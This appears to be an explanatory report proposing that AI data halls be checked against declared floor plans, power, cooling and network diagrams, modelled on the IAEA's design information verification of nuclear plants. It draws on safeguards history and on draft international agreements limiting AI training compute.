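# Checking AI data halls against their declared design

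## What would be checked in an AI data hall, and why

In design information verification (DIV), a State sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drawings and descriptions of a civil nuclear plant, and the agency's inspectors then visit to see whether the plant matches them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar check for buildings that house AI chips, so that no one can build one with a hidden room full of undeclared computers.

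The chips to be checked are accelerators, processors designed to do the arithmetic of AI models in bulk. Developers train their largest models on many thousands of them at once. Accelerators are expensive, come from few factories and need a lot of electricity, so many proposals for international agreements on AI start with them. Under these proposals, each State would declare where its accelerators are and let outsiders confirm how they are being used.

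The value of a declaration depends on how complete it is. Suppose an operator (the company or State body that runs a site) declares 11,520 accelerators and inspectors count 11,520. The count covers only the racks they visited, so they still do not know whether a locked room behind the batteries holds 700 more, whether a second power cable bypasses the meter, or whether a fibre under the floor connects the declared machines to others in the next building.

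Other monitoring methods depend on whether the data hall matches its declared design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that an operator could later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The scheme fails if a cable bypasses the device, and the paper does not cover how to prevent undeclared computing resources. Power meters have the same limit, since a meter measures only the feed it sits on. Someone has to inspect the building to establish that there are no other feeds or cables.

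The terms used here come from nuclear safeguards. A declaration is a State's or operator's statement of what a facility contains and where. The design information questionnaire (DIQ) is the IAEA form on which a State declares a facility's layout, equipment and flows. Design information examination (DIE) is the desk review of that declaration, before and between visits. Design information verification (DIV) is the on-site check, in which inspectors compare the facility and its use with the declared design. An inspectorate for AI data halls, whether a treaty organisation, another State or an auditor, would do both DIE and DIV.

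### Three paths through the building

*Data centers* (Pigman, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a concrete warehouse filled with thousands of servers in racks of a standard 19-inch width. A data hall is the room or building section where those racks stand, together with the power, cooling and network rooms that serve it. An invented hall, used here for illustration, has 160 racks of 72 accelerators each, 11,520 in all. It draws about 25 megawatts (MW) at the meter, or roughly 156 kilowatts per rack, including each rack's share of the cooling load and electrical losses. Such a site is large but not rare, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW.

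Electricity reaches the site at high voltage, and a transformer in the substation steps it down. It then enters the switchgear room, where steel cabinets hold the breakers that connect, protect and isolate each onward cable. Further transformers lower the voltage again. If the grid fails, banks of batteries in the battery room carry the load for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start. Overhead conductors called busways carry power above the rows, and a cable drops from the busway to each rack. Power supplies in the rack convert the power to the low-voltage direct current that the chips use. Engineers record the route on a single-line diagram, which shows each electrical path as one line with its transformers, breakers and ratings.

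An undeclared addition to the hall's power path would look ordinary. A breaker labelled "spare" might be closed and carrying current, with its cable leaving through the back wall. The generator yard might hold one more generator than the hall needs. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a planned extension, so an inspector would want a drawing to compare the equipment with.

Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, which must be removed. In a dense AI hall, liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a separate loop of building water, which pipes carry to a cooling plant room and then to outdoor equipment. Less dense halls use fans and chilled air to carry heat away from the chips.

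The outdoor cooling equipment depends on the size of the load. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW site rejects its heat through arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which is unusual for a building of its size. At 1 MW, operators commonly use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A hidden room on a declared site could therefore be cooled without attracting attention. It could have its own small unit on the roof of the office wing, or it could draw coolant from the main loop through a valve and a pair of insulated pipes that run into a wall, which need not change how anything looks outdoors.

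The third path carries data. An accelerator exchanges results with its neighbours in the rack over short, very fast links, usually copper. Data bound for another rack goes through a network card and an optical fibre to a switch, then often through a second layer of switches that joins the rows. Traffic that leaves the building passes through routers to the network entry room, where the telephone and internet carriers' cables come in from ducts under the street. Most halls also have a separate, slower network for storage, users and maintenance. The network topology is the record of which port connects to which.

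Cables are the easiest of the three to add. A fibre is thinner than a pencil, draws no power along its length, and looks like the thousands of others in the same tray. The sign of an undeclared cable would be a port in use that the topology lists as empty, or a bundle that continues past the last rack. In the network entry room, the sign might be a second duct or a carrier's cable that the operator never listed.

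Most of these additions have to pass through a wall, floor or roof, using an opening for a cable, pipe or duct that builders call a penetration. Computers in a hidden room always need power and cooling, but they need a data cable only if they work together with the declared machines or with the outside world. An operator could instead carry training data in on storage drives and carry the finished model out the same way, so a check that found no undeclared data cables would not rule out a hidden room.

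### Agreements that would need the check

How much an inspectorate needs to know about a building depends on the rule it is verifying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verifying that a test of an AI model was authentic. Hidden rooms matter most for locating chips. Cabling may matter more for verifying a limit on training. One method that Scher and Thiergart find promising would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. The chips could still answer users' text queries, but they could not train a large model together efficiently. A few undeclared fibres between the groups would defeat this restriction. The layout matters least for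 tests of models, where the inspectorate mainly needs to establish that it has the right model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that States could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would do this by installing purpose-built verification hardware on site.

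A fully drafted example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

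The draft centers on the "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their housings total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they share work over a network. A single modern optical link can exceed that bandwidth. Every covered cluster would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Within 120 days, each State would submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the interconnects between them, and would renew it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

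None of the articles on declared facilities, monitoring and challenge inspections mentions a floor plan or a power diagram, but applying them takes a good deal of knowledge about the building. The last column of this table lists that knowledge, as inferred from the articles.

| Article in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Obligation | What the inspectorate would have to know about the hall |
|---|---|---|
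| V, chip consolidation | All covered clusters stand in declared facilities, open to physical inspection | Where the facility ends, and every room in it that could hold a rack |
| V, register | States list chips and their interconnects | Where each cable goes, including those that leave the hall |
| VII, chip use | Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic monitor the chips continuously | Every feed, cooling pipe and cable, so that the sensors miss none |
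| VII, power-off | Where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, operators switch the hardware off and inspectors confirm that it stays off | Every source of supply, including generators and batteries |
| X, challenge inspections | A State admits inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition's call | Which parts of the building have changed since the last visit |

The power-off row matters because it bears on whether a complete shutdown would work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort of any such regime because, they argue, an operator can cut power to all chips in a facility from a single point. That holds if the hall's single-line diagram is complete, but an unrecorded feed could keep some of the chips running after the switch opens.

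The draft's thresholds also mean that even a small addition can be worrying. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, less than 0.05 per cent of what the example hall takes from the grid. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half of their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. If the example hall held one undeclared rack of 72 accelerators, each no better than an H100, that rack would pass the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months on the same assumptions. Ten such racks would take 16 days. These figures are illustrations for an invented hall, and they ignore the losses from spreading a training run over several racks, but they give the scale. Inspectors under this draft would be looking for single undeclared racks as well as large hidden areas.

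Tracking chips is a reasonable alternative to inspecting buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to looking for secret data centres, because a handful of companies make the chips and because many scattered sites can increasingly train one model together. If inspectors could follow every accelerator from the factory to its rack, there would be no untracked chips to put in a hidden room. But many existing chips have not been traced. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a known owning company, and they expect that further work would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They also find that satellites are good at detecting data centres above about 10 MW but poor at detecting smaller ones. Someone hiding a few hundred chips might find a declared site attractive, since its declared use already explains the heavy power lines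 and cooling towers.

Someone willing to cheat in a declared data hall might equally prefer an undeclared warehouse that inspectors don't visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the IAEA's safeguards, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. Layout checks therefore make sense alongside chip tracking and intelligence about other sites, but would be a poor replacement for either.

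### The status of the idea

DIV for data halls is still a proposal in the research literature. Baker and colleagues give it a short entry among their supplementary mechanisms, and they list pilot programmes among the work that AI verification in general still needs. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. They found on-site inspectors in seven and a registry of chip locations in seven, but their tables have no row for declared layouts. This is partly because they merged similar policies, since the proposal by Baker and colleagues is one of the eight, but the omission still suggests that the subject has had little attention. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report lists the inspectors' tasks as counting chips, examining them for tampering, auditing security and setting up cameras, but does not include comparing the building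 with its drawings.

Technology is probably not what holds inspections back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to the same paper, the most demanding level of audit in the literature is not yet feasible. It combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception. More ambitious designs for a monitored facility are at an earlier stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a reference architecture so that it can be criticised on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

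The MIRI draft has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist. They outline a gradual route instead. The United States and China would start with limited declarations about AI hardware, then make confidential yearly disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centres, and only then test methods of verifying what the chips do. A declaration of layouts would fit after the second step, though their outline does not include one.

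Some information about layouts already reaches outsiders for other reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI, a research group, confirmed details of large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. A permit application is a kind of declaration, but the planning or building authority that reads it has no reason to look for hidden computers. A layout check could be added to commercial security standards, which already bring auditors into data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys the most widely used of these standards against the threat of hostile states and disloyal insiders who want to steal models or sabotage training. An auditor with that brief is protecting the operator from intruders, whereas an inspectorate would be checking what the operator itself might have concealed, and would need a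 right of access that does not depend on the operator choosing to hire it.

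## How the IAEA checks a nuclear plant against its drawings

The IAEA follows a nuclear plant's design from the decision to build it until it is dismantled. The State first describes the plant in a Design Information Questionnaire (DIQ). Analysts examine the answers, and inspectors then visit during construction, before start-up and about once a year during operation. They make a final check when the plant closes. Most of this work is repeat checks, because few plants are new. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) cites the IAEA's annual report for 2007 for a total of 949 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and estimates that only about 30 of them were under construction or starting up.

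### The duty to declare

The duty to declare a design comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty requires States without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each of these States signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. The agreement requires the State to supply design information for its nuclear facilities and allows the IAEA to send inspectors to verify it.

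Operators hold the drawings, so each State also needs an authority that collects them and laws that oblige operators to cooperate. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.78 Facility information and verification* requires anyone who holds or applies for a construction permit or licence to submit facility information when the Commission asks for it in writing, and to let the IAEA verify it. An agreement on data halls would need similar national laws, because States would sign it but companies run most of the halls.

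INFCIRC/153 requires a State to declare a new facility as early as possible before nuclear material enters it. Code 3.1 of a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the exact deadline. The standard wording of 1976 gave States until 180 days before the plant was due to first receive nuclear material. By then the builders would have poured the concrete and installed most of the equipment, so inspectors could still measure the rooms but could no longer see under the floors or inside the walls.

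In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors moved the deadline for design information years earlier. It called on States to send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a facility, to authorise its construction or to modify it. States then add detail during design, construction and commissioning. This rule is called modified Code 3.1.

### The dispute with Iran

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003. In 2007 it said it would return to the 1976 wording, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. It applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal until 2021.

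The IAEA holds that Iran cannot withdraw from the rule on its own. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA and the State to change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement", without amending the main safeguards agreement. The IAEA takes this to mean that both must agree to any change. In June the Board of the IAEA (2026) again stressed that Iran is legally obliged to implement modified Code 3.1, and stated that Iran could not unilaterally amend or suspend its safeguards agreement.

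Under the 1976 wording, a State can spend years building a plant in secret without breaching its duty to declare the design. If inspectors or a foreign intelligence service discover the half-built plant, the State can reply that the deadline has not yet passed. Under modified Code 3.1, the undeclared construction is already a violation. Rules for data halls would require the same choice of deadline, and a late one would let an operator explain any unlisted extension as a project it did not yet have to declare.

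An early deadline does not guarantee access. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, September 2025). The Director General asked Iran for updated DIQs for the affected facilities (IAEA, November 2025). The drawings on file presumably no longer matched the buildings.

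In February the IAEA (2026) reported that it was ready to discuss how to carry out inspections and design information verification (DIV) at the attacked sites, and to take Iran's security concerns into account. Iran had already replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to a June report by the IAEA (2026). The same report covers IFEP, a new plant that would enrich uranium. The IAEA had cancelled a design information examination (DIE) and a DIV there in June 2025, and was still asking to carry them out eight months later. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, quotes the IAEA's statement that it stopped verification activities in Iran after 28 February 2026.

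### From the questionnaire to a plan for visits

A completed Design Information Questionnaire (DIQ) identifies the plant and gives its purpose, capacity and location. It describes the plant's layout and any features that help inspectors contain, watch or measure the nuclear material. It also gives the material's form, location and flow, and sets out the operator's accounting procedures. When the plant changes, the State sends a written addendum.

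The later checks depend on how good these answers are. Detailed answers make a visit easier to plan because the IAEA can tell the operator which rooms and experts it will need. The United States supplied model answers in the late 1970s to help States fill in the form, but Durst and colleagues found that nobody had revised them by 2009.

In the DIE, analysts look for gaps and contradictions in the declaration. They compare it with engineering drawings, photographs, test data and published material such as magazine articles and company brochures. They send questions to the operator through the national authority. In a guide for States on verification activities, the IAEA (2014) describes how this worked for one large plant. Its experts drew their own process diagrams from the operator's documents and went through them with the plant's engineers. The blending engineer joined the meeting when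 they discussed blending nuclear material.

The guide also recommends that both sides record the version number of every document, because a plant can change many times between the first drawing and the last. An inspector using an outdated drawing may report a false discrepancy or miss a real one.

The IAEA uses the design information examination (DIE) to prepare an essential equipment list, which covers the equipment, systems and structures the plant needs to do its declared work. When choosing items, the analysts consider how easily the operator could buy, modify or reinstall each one, and whether inspectors would notice if it did. The operator must tell the IAEA before changing anything on the list.

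The analysts also write a DIV plan, which sets out what inspectors should check in each phase of the plant's life. The IAEA's safeguards manual divides the work into 16 kinds of activity. Most concern nuclear material and its records, but others could apply to almost any industrial building, such as checks of the general building design, of utilities and support systems, and of penetrations through the containment, the structure that keeps material from leaving unseen.

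### Construction and start-up

The longest account of these visits comes from Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan built to separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began talking to the IAEA in the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s, inspectors started to examine the drawings at the company's Tokyo office, where both sides kept them under seal.

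Construction began in 1996. Inspectors first checked the depth of the excavations, because many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels and an extra one would be very hard to find later. They visited about every three months at this stage, and monthly once the builders were installing pipes and vessels. The company set up a team to tell the inspectors when each area was ready. Even so, work continued around the clock, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked their view.

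Inspectors use these early visits to record what construction will later hide. They may photograph the wooden or steel forms before workers pour concrete into them. They also trace pipes from end to end and note each point where a pipe passes through a containment wall, according to the IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*. If an item will end up somewhere inaccessible, they may visit the supplier to see it before delivery.

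During commissioning, inspectors confirm that the finished plant matches the declared design. At Rokkasho they also watched engineers calibrate the process vessels, so that a level reading could later be converted into a volume of solution. Commissioning was the best time for this, because radiation makes many of the rooms almost inaccessible once used fuel enters the process. The IAEA may seal such rooms after checking them. If engineers need to go back in, an inspector can watch the work and then renew the seal.

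Durst and colleagues warn that the lessons of Rokkasho apply mainly to large, complex chemical plants. A data hall has no radioactive rooms, so inspectors could return to most areas at any time. Buried structures would still be a problem, as they were at Rokkasho, so the visits before each concrete pour seem worth copying.

### Yearly checks and closure

While a plant is operating, inspectors usually repeat the DIV once a year, together with the annual check of its nuclear material. Under the safeguards manual, they select a limited number of objectives from the DIV plan, and each visit adds to what the IAEA already knows. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide for reprocessing plants, verifying everything would usually take too many staff and disrupt the operator too much, so inspectors are expected to check a random sample of the less important structures and equipment, and a different selection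 of activities on each visit.

Because inspectors choose rooms at random, the operator cannot know which ones they will ask to see, but an undeclared change in a minor room could also go unnoticed for several years. This is a greater weakness for data halls than for reprocessing plants, because the covert equipment could be a single rack, which would fit in a minor room.

The DIV gives inspectors wider access than a routine inspection, in which they may visit only the strategic points that the IAEA and the State have agreed for that plant. During a DIV, they can also ask to see storage rooms, control rooms and other places that contain no nuclear material.

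A major modification needs its own visits. The IAEA gives the example of a store for used reactor fuel that was extended with new cooling ponds while fuel remained in the old ones. The State sent the new drawings, the timetable and the planned capacity in advance, and IAEA analysts asked how they would confirm that the work added no new openings to the store. The builders put up a temporary wall between the old and new parts, and cameras watched for movements of fuel. When a crane near the wall blocked a camera, inspectors compared the store's dimensions with the design to confirm that the routes by which fuel could leave had not changed. After the temporary wall came down, they walked through the enlarged building and checked again for new openings.

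The IAEA has the right to carry out DIV at a plant until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. To decommission it, the operator has to remove all nuclear material, and either remove the items on the essential equipment list or make them unusable. A plant that has only shut down is still subject to DIV, because the operator could restart it.

### What an inspector does on the day

*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists seven things the IAEA needs to verify. The paper reports on a workshop that Idaho National Laboratory held in March 2009, and Durst and colleagues wrote the full workshop report. The right-hand column of this table summarises the methods from the two documents.

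| What inspectors verify | How they check it |
|---|---|
| Name and location of the facility | Compare the declared address and map with the place itself, using satellite positioning and sometimes satellite images |
| External size, dimensions and manner of construction | Measure the building and compare it with the plans and with similar plants, to estimate its capacity |
| Size of the main process areas, and that no undeclared basement, sub-basement or pipe trench adds to them | Measure the rooms and look closely at hallways, doorways, trenches, mezzanines and upper decks that could lead to more space |
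| Size, number and layout of essential equipment, vessels and piping | Count and measure the items, and compare them with the installation drawings |
| Path of nuclear material, with its entries, exits and measurement points | Follow the declared path and look for other ways that material could leave |
| Storage areas, material held up in the process, and features for containment and surveillance | Survey the areas and decide where seals and cameras should go |
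| Safeguards instruments, installed or planned | Watch or perform calibrations, and check accuracy and data security |

The visit begins with a meeting where inspectors explain what they plan to do and the operator explains any obstacles. The inspectors then walk through the plant with its drawings and measure rooms with a construction tape or a handheld laser distance meter. They also compare what they see with photographs, notes and sketches from earlier visits. In the control room, they may read the instruments to check whether the plant is running as declared. In some places, they wipe surfaces to collect traces of material for analysis.

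Much of the check depends on inspectors noticing something out of place and asking about it. In the IAEA's example, an inspector who sees a flask in an unexpected spot has to find out why it is there, preferably during the same visit.

Comparing photographs by eye is difficult. In 2009 many of the reference pictures were Polaroid prints. Durst and colleagues called the pipework of an enrichment plant "mind-numbingly complex and repetitive" and doubted that inspectors could reliably spot a change in it. Rows of identical racks and cable trays would cause the same difficulty in a data hall. Inspectors also often lacked the documents they needed, because the reference material was locked away in another part of the site.

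### The 2009 workshop and practice since then

Former IAEA inspectors at the workshop stressed that design information verification had little automation and relied heavily on each inspector's knowledge and experience. Many inspectors had trained as physicists or instrument specialists and had never learned to read engineering drawings. The workshop participants recommended courses of three days to a week to teach this skill.

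Better equipment existed but was scarce. From 2002, inspectors at Rokkasho used a laser range finder that scans a whole room and builds a three-dimensional image of it. On a later visit, its software could highlight anything that had moved by about a centimetre. In 2009 the IAEA owned three of these scanners, all of an older model, and kept one permanently at Rokkasho. Bean and colleagues estimated that about 40 of some 250 inspectors had trained on the scanner, and perhaps 30 of those still worked for the agency.

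Durst and colleagues put the price of a newer scanner at $150,000 to $200,000, which is small for an international agency. They suggest that the scanners were used so little because the scans were almost as detailed as photographs. At Rokkasho, the authorities and the operator made sure that no inspector took the data back to Vienna.

The US Department of Energy sponsored the workshop, and its laboratories were developing several of the tools that the participants recommended for further funding. This may have influenced the recommendations. The number of trained inspectors was the participants' estimate. Their criticism of existing practice is more convincing because many of them had done the work themselves.

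The workshop also found that the IAEA had no good way to detect equipment hidden behind walls or under floors. One proposal was to combine the scanner with a gamma-ray camera, which could reveal a hidden pipe full of nuclear material. This would not help in a data hall, because computers do not emit gamma rays.

Practice seems to have changed gradually since 2009. In its 2014 guide, the IAEA says inspectors may map pipework with three-dimensional laser scanners, but it still describes them walking through a plant with detailed building plans and looking for features missing from the drawings. The 2019 guide has much the same description, but puts more weight on early cooperation with designers, so that a new plant has suitable places for cameras, seals and cables. The counts of scanners and trained inspectors are now 17 years old, and the IAEA may well have more of both.

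The workshop's main lesson for data halls is that an inspectorate would need staff who can read electrical and network drawings and who know what an ordinary hall looks like. It would also need scanners, but it could buy those fairly quickly.

### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared facilities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but they had not found the programme because, in practice, the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material that States declared. It looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in a State. It also evaluated each facility separately, so nobody was responsible for checking whether a State's activities made sense as a whole.

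Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they did not enter. Checking the declared buildings more carefully would not have revealed it. A declaration for a data hall should therefore cover the whole site, including offices, stores and buildings that supposedly contain no computers.

In the argument that followed the discovery, some States held that the IAEA could verify only what they had declared. But INFCIRC/153 refers to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material that a State reported. In several decisions between 1991 and 1995, the Board confirmed that the IAEA must verify that declarations are both correct and complete. Modified Code 3.1 dates from the same years.

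The Board also confirmed in 1992 that the IAEA could request special inspections at undeclared places. The IAEA requested one the following year in North Korea, where inspectors had found inconsistencies in the State's declaration. Satellite images from another State had helped the IAEA identify two sites to visit. North Korea refused. The IAEA could not force entry, and the Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

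When it checks a plant's design, the IAEA now compares the Design Information Questionnaire (DIQ) with everything else it knows about the State, including satellite images and intelligence from other governments. It can still have questions about a building that matches its drawings if, for example, the State has bought more equipment than its declared plants could use.

The Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, widened inspectors' access. A State that adopts it must describe every building on a nuclear site, even those that hold no nuclear material. The IAEA can then ask to enter any of them, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours during a DIV or an inspection on the same site. An inspector who finds an unlisted pipe leaving a plant can therefore ask for same-day access to the building it leads to.

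## What an operator would declare, and how it can be checked before a visit

The IAEA's questionnaire for nuclear reactors is a useful starting point for a data-hall form, because many of its questions concern the building rather than the nuclear material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) version for operators, *Design Information Questionnaire* (2020), has 59 questions. The operator attaches maps of the site and its surroundings, plans of the fences, entrances and storage areas, and a diagram of the coolant circuit with the flow, temperature and pressure at its main points. The NRC estimates that one response takes 360 hours of work. The current version from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), has almost the same questions and is marked "highly confidential".

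A data-hall questionnaire could keep the questions about the site, the layout and the coolant, and replace those about fuel with questions about racks, electricity and cables.

| Field | What the operator would supply | Violation it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | A map of the whole site, with every building and its use, and the substations and cable ducts at the edge | Computers in an office block or store that draw power from the declared hall |
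| Floor plans | Every level, room, shaft and void, with its dimensions and use | A hidden room, or a computer room under another name |
| Penetration schedule | A numbered list of openings through walls, floors and roofs, with their contents and where they lead | Power, coolant or data going to an undeclared space |
| Single-line diagram | Every source of electricity and each path from it to the racks, with ratings | A second feed, or a circuit that bypasses the meter |
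| Cooling diagram | Pumps, heat exchangers, pipe branches and valves, with design flows and temperatures | Coolant going to computers that the rack list omits |
| Rack positions | A numbered position for each rack, filled or empty, with its power rating and number of accelerators | An extra rack, or a denser one in place of a declared one |
| Network topology | Every port and the port at the other end of its cable, including the carriers' lines | Links between groups of chips that should stay apart, or an unmonitored connection to the outside |
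| Planned changes | Building work and new equipment that the operator has authorised, with dates and rooms | Unlisted construction that the operator later explains as a planned extension |

### How much detail is enough

The drawings' level of detail should depend on the smallest violation that matters. Under the MIRI draft, that is less than one rack, so the drawings should be detailed enough that adding a single rack would make them wrong.

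The figures for the example hall are illustrative. The hall has one storey and a footprint of 60 by 40 metres, including its power, cooling and network rooms. Each of its 160 racks draws 130 kW, so the computing load is 20.8 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add a fifth, bringing the total at the meter to about 25 MW.

The operator's floor plans should give dimensions to the centimetre, because coarser rounding could conceal a small room. A hidden room of 2 by 3 metres would hold one rack and leave space to open its doors, but it would take up only 6 of the hall's 2,400 square metres, or 0.25 per cent. If the operator rounded the plans to the nearest 10 centimetres, the area along a 40-metre wall could be wrong by 2 square metres, and a few such errors would add up to the area of the hidden room. Giving dimensions to the centimetre would take the operator little extra work, since architects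 usually work in millimetres. The plans should also include spaces that nobody normally enters, such as the gap under a raised floor, the space above a ceiling and vertical shafts. Some servers are less than 5 centimetres high, so even a low space could hold a few.

A size threshold works less well for penetrations. A power cable for one rack is a few centimetres thick, but an optical fibre would fit through a screw hole, so a rule that exempted small openings would exempt fibres too. The operator could instead list every opening and describe the cables in each as a bundle. Builders often keep such a list already, because they have to seal openings in fire-resistant walls.

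The single-line diagram should continue down to the breaker that supplies each rack. If it ended at the main switchboard, inspectors would be unable to distinguish one undeclared rack within a load 160 times its size. Inspectors would not need the settings of the protective relays or the control software.

The IAEA's requirement to state flows and temperatures is worth copying for the cooling diagram, because an analyst can use them to calculate how much heat the water removes. That heat equals the water's mass flow multiplied by its specific heat (about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree) and its rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 degrees, one 130-kilowatt rack needs about 3 litres a second, and the whole example hall needs about 500. The operator would need to explain a branch pipe with a design flow of 3 litres a second and no rack at the end.

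The declared rack positions should include empty ones that already have power and coolant, since an operator could fill these quickly. The declared network topology should identify both ends of every cable, including cables in the storage and maintenance networks. It doesn't need to include the machines' network addresses, the software on the switches or anything about the models that run in the hall.

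US nuclear rules offer a model for declaring the site boundary. According to the text on FindLaw, a licensee must supply a map of the site, give the size of each building and the general nature of the activities in it, and report later changes. A data-hall map would also need to show who uses the equipment just outside the fence, because a substation next door may serve the hall, the neighbours or both.

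The planned-changes field should work like modified Code 3.1, requiring the operator to declare an extension once it decides to build it. A data-hall inspectorate would have to decide which changes justify an extra visit, since a new row of racks matters more than a new office.

One company may not be able to supply the whole declaration. In a colocation data centre, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers and networks. The landlord could provide the floor plans and the power diagram, but might know little about the cables inside a customer's locked cage. Each customer would have to declare its own racks and topology, and somebody would need to check that the declarations together covered every area.

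### Design, as-built and current records

The operator would also have to state what each drawing represents. A design drawing shows what the engineers intended. An as-built drawing shows what the contractors had installed when they finished, and a current drawing adds every change since then. These can differ for ordinary reasons, such as an electrician moving a cable tray to avoid a pipe.

Inspectors would use the design drawings during construction, the as-built record when the hall starts up, and the current record after that. They should keep the old versions, since a doorway that appears in the design but not in the as-built plan might lead to a sealed-off room.

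European energy reporting has a similar rule for planned and actual figures. In September 2026 the European Commission approved a regulation on sustainability labels for data centres. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), operators of unfinished sites may submit the values they expect to reach after two calendar years of operation. From the first year of operation, they must submit actual values.

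All the current drawings should describe the hall on the same date. If the rack list dates from March and the power diagram from June, an analyst can't tell whether a mismatch is a violation or three months of normal work. Averages are worse because they understate recent changes. Under current European rules, an operator whose installed computing power changes during the year reports a weighted average. If the example hall gained ten racks on 1 October, its installed load would rise by 1.3 MW, but the yearly average would rise by only about 0.33 MW.

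### The layout and the hardware inventory

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a different declaration, the hardware inventory report. She lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate States' nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and computing hardware. She then considers how feasible each equivalent is technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start.

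The proposed inventory report is the data-centre equivalent of the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA uses these listings to calculate whether any material is missing. The data centre's operator or developer would list all the hardware in use, including chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and submit the list privately to a central authority.

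Such a report would cover equipment, whereas a design declaration covers the building and the connections within it. An inventory of the example hall could correctly list 11,520 accelerators and every switch, yet omit an empty room with a 1 MW feed. A floor plan would show that room, but not which chips were in the racks next door. The two declarations should therefore use the same rack numbers, so that an inspector can trace a serial number to a position on the plan, and then to the breaker and ports that serve it.

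Krawec rates the feasibility of the inventory report as low for now, because it needs an authority that can compel developers to report. A compulsory design declaration would face the same obstacle. Voluntary reporting by AI developers, which she rates as medium, could be a way to begin. A few operators could try out the questionnaire before any treaty exists, although those with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer.

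### Checking the documents against one another

The desk review starts with simple arithmetic, because the fields of the questionnaire overlap. This table applies it to the example hall.

| Calculation | Result | What should agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| 160 racks × 72 accelerators | 11,520 accelerators | The hardware inventory and the accelerator ports in the topology |
| 160 racks × 130 kW | 20.8 MW of computing load | The rack circuits on the single-line diagram and the heat load on the cooling diagram |
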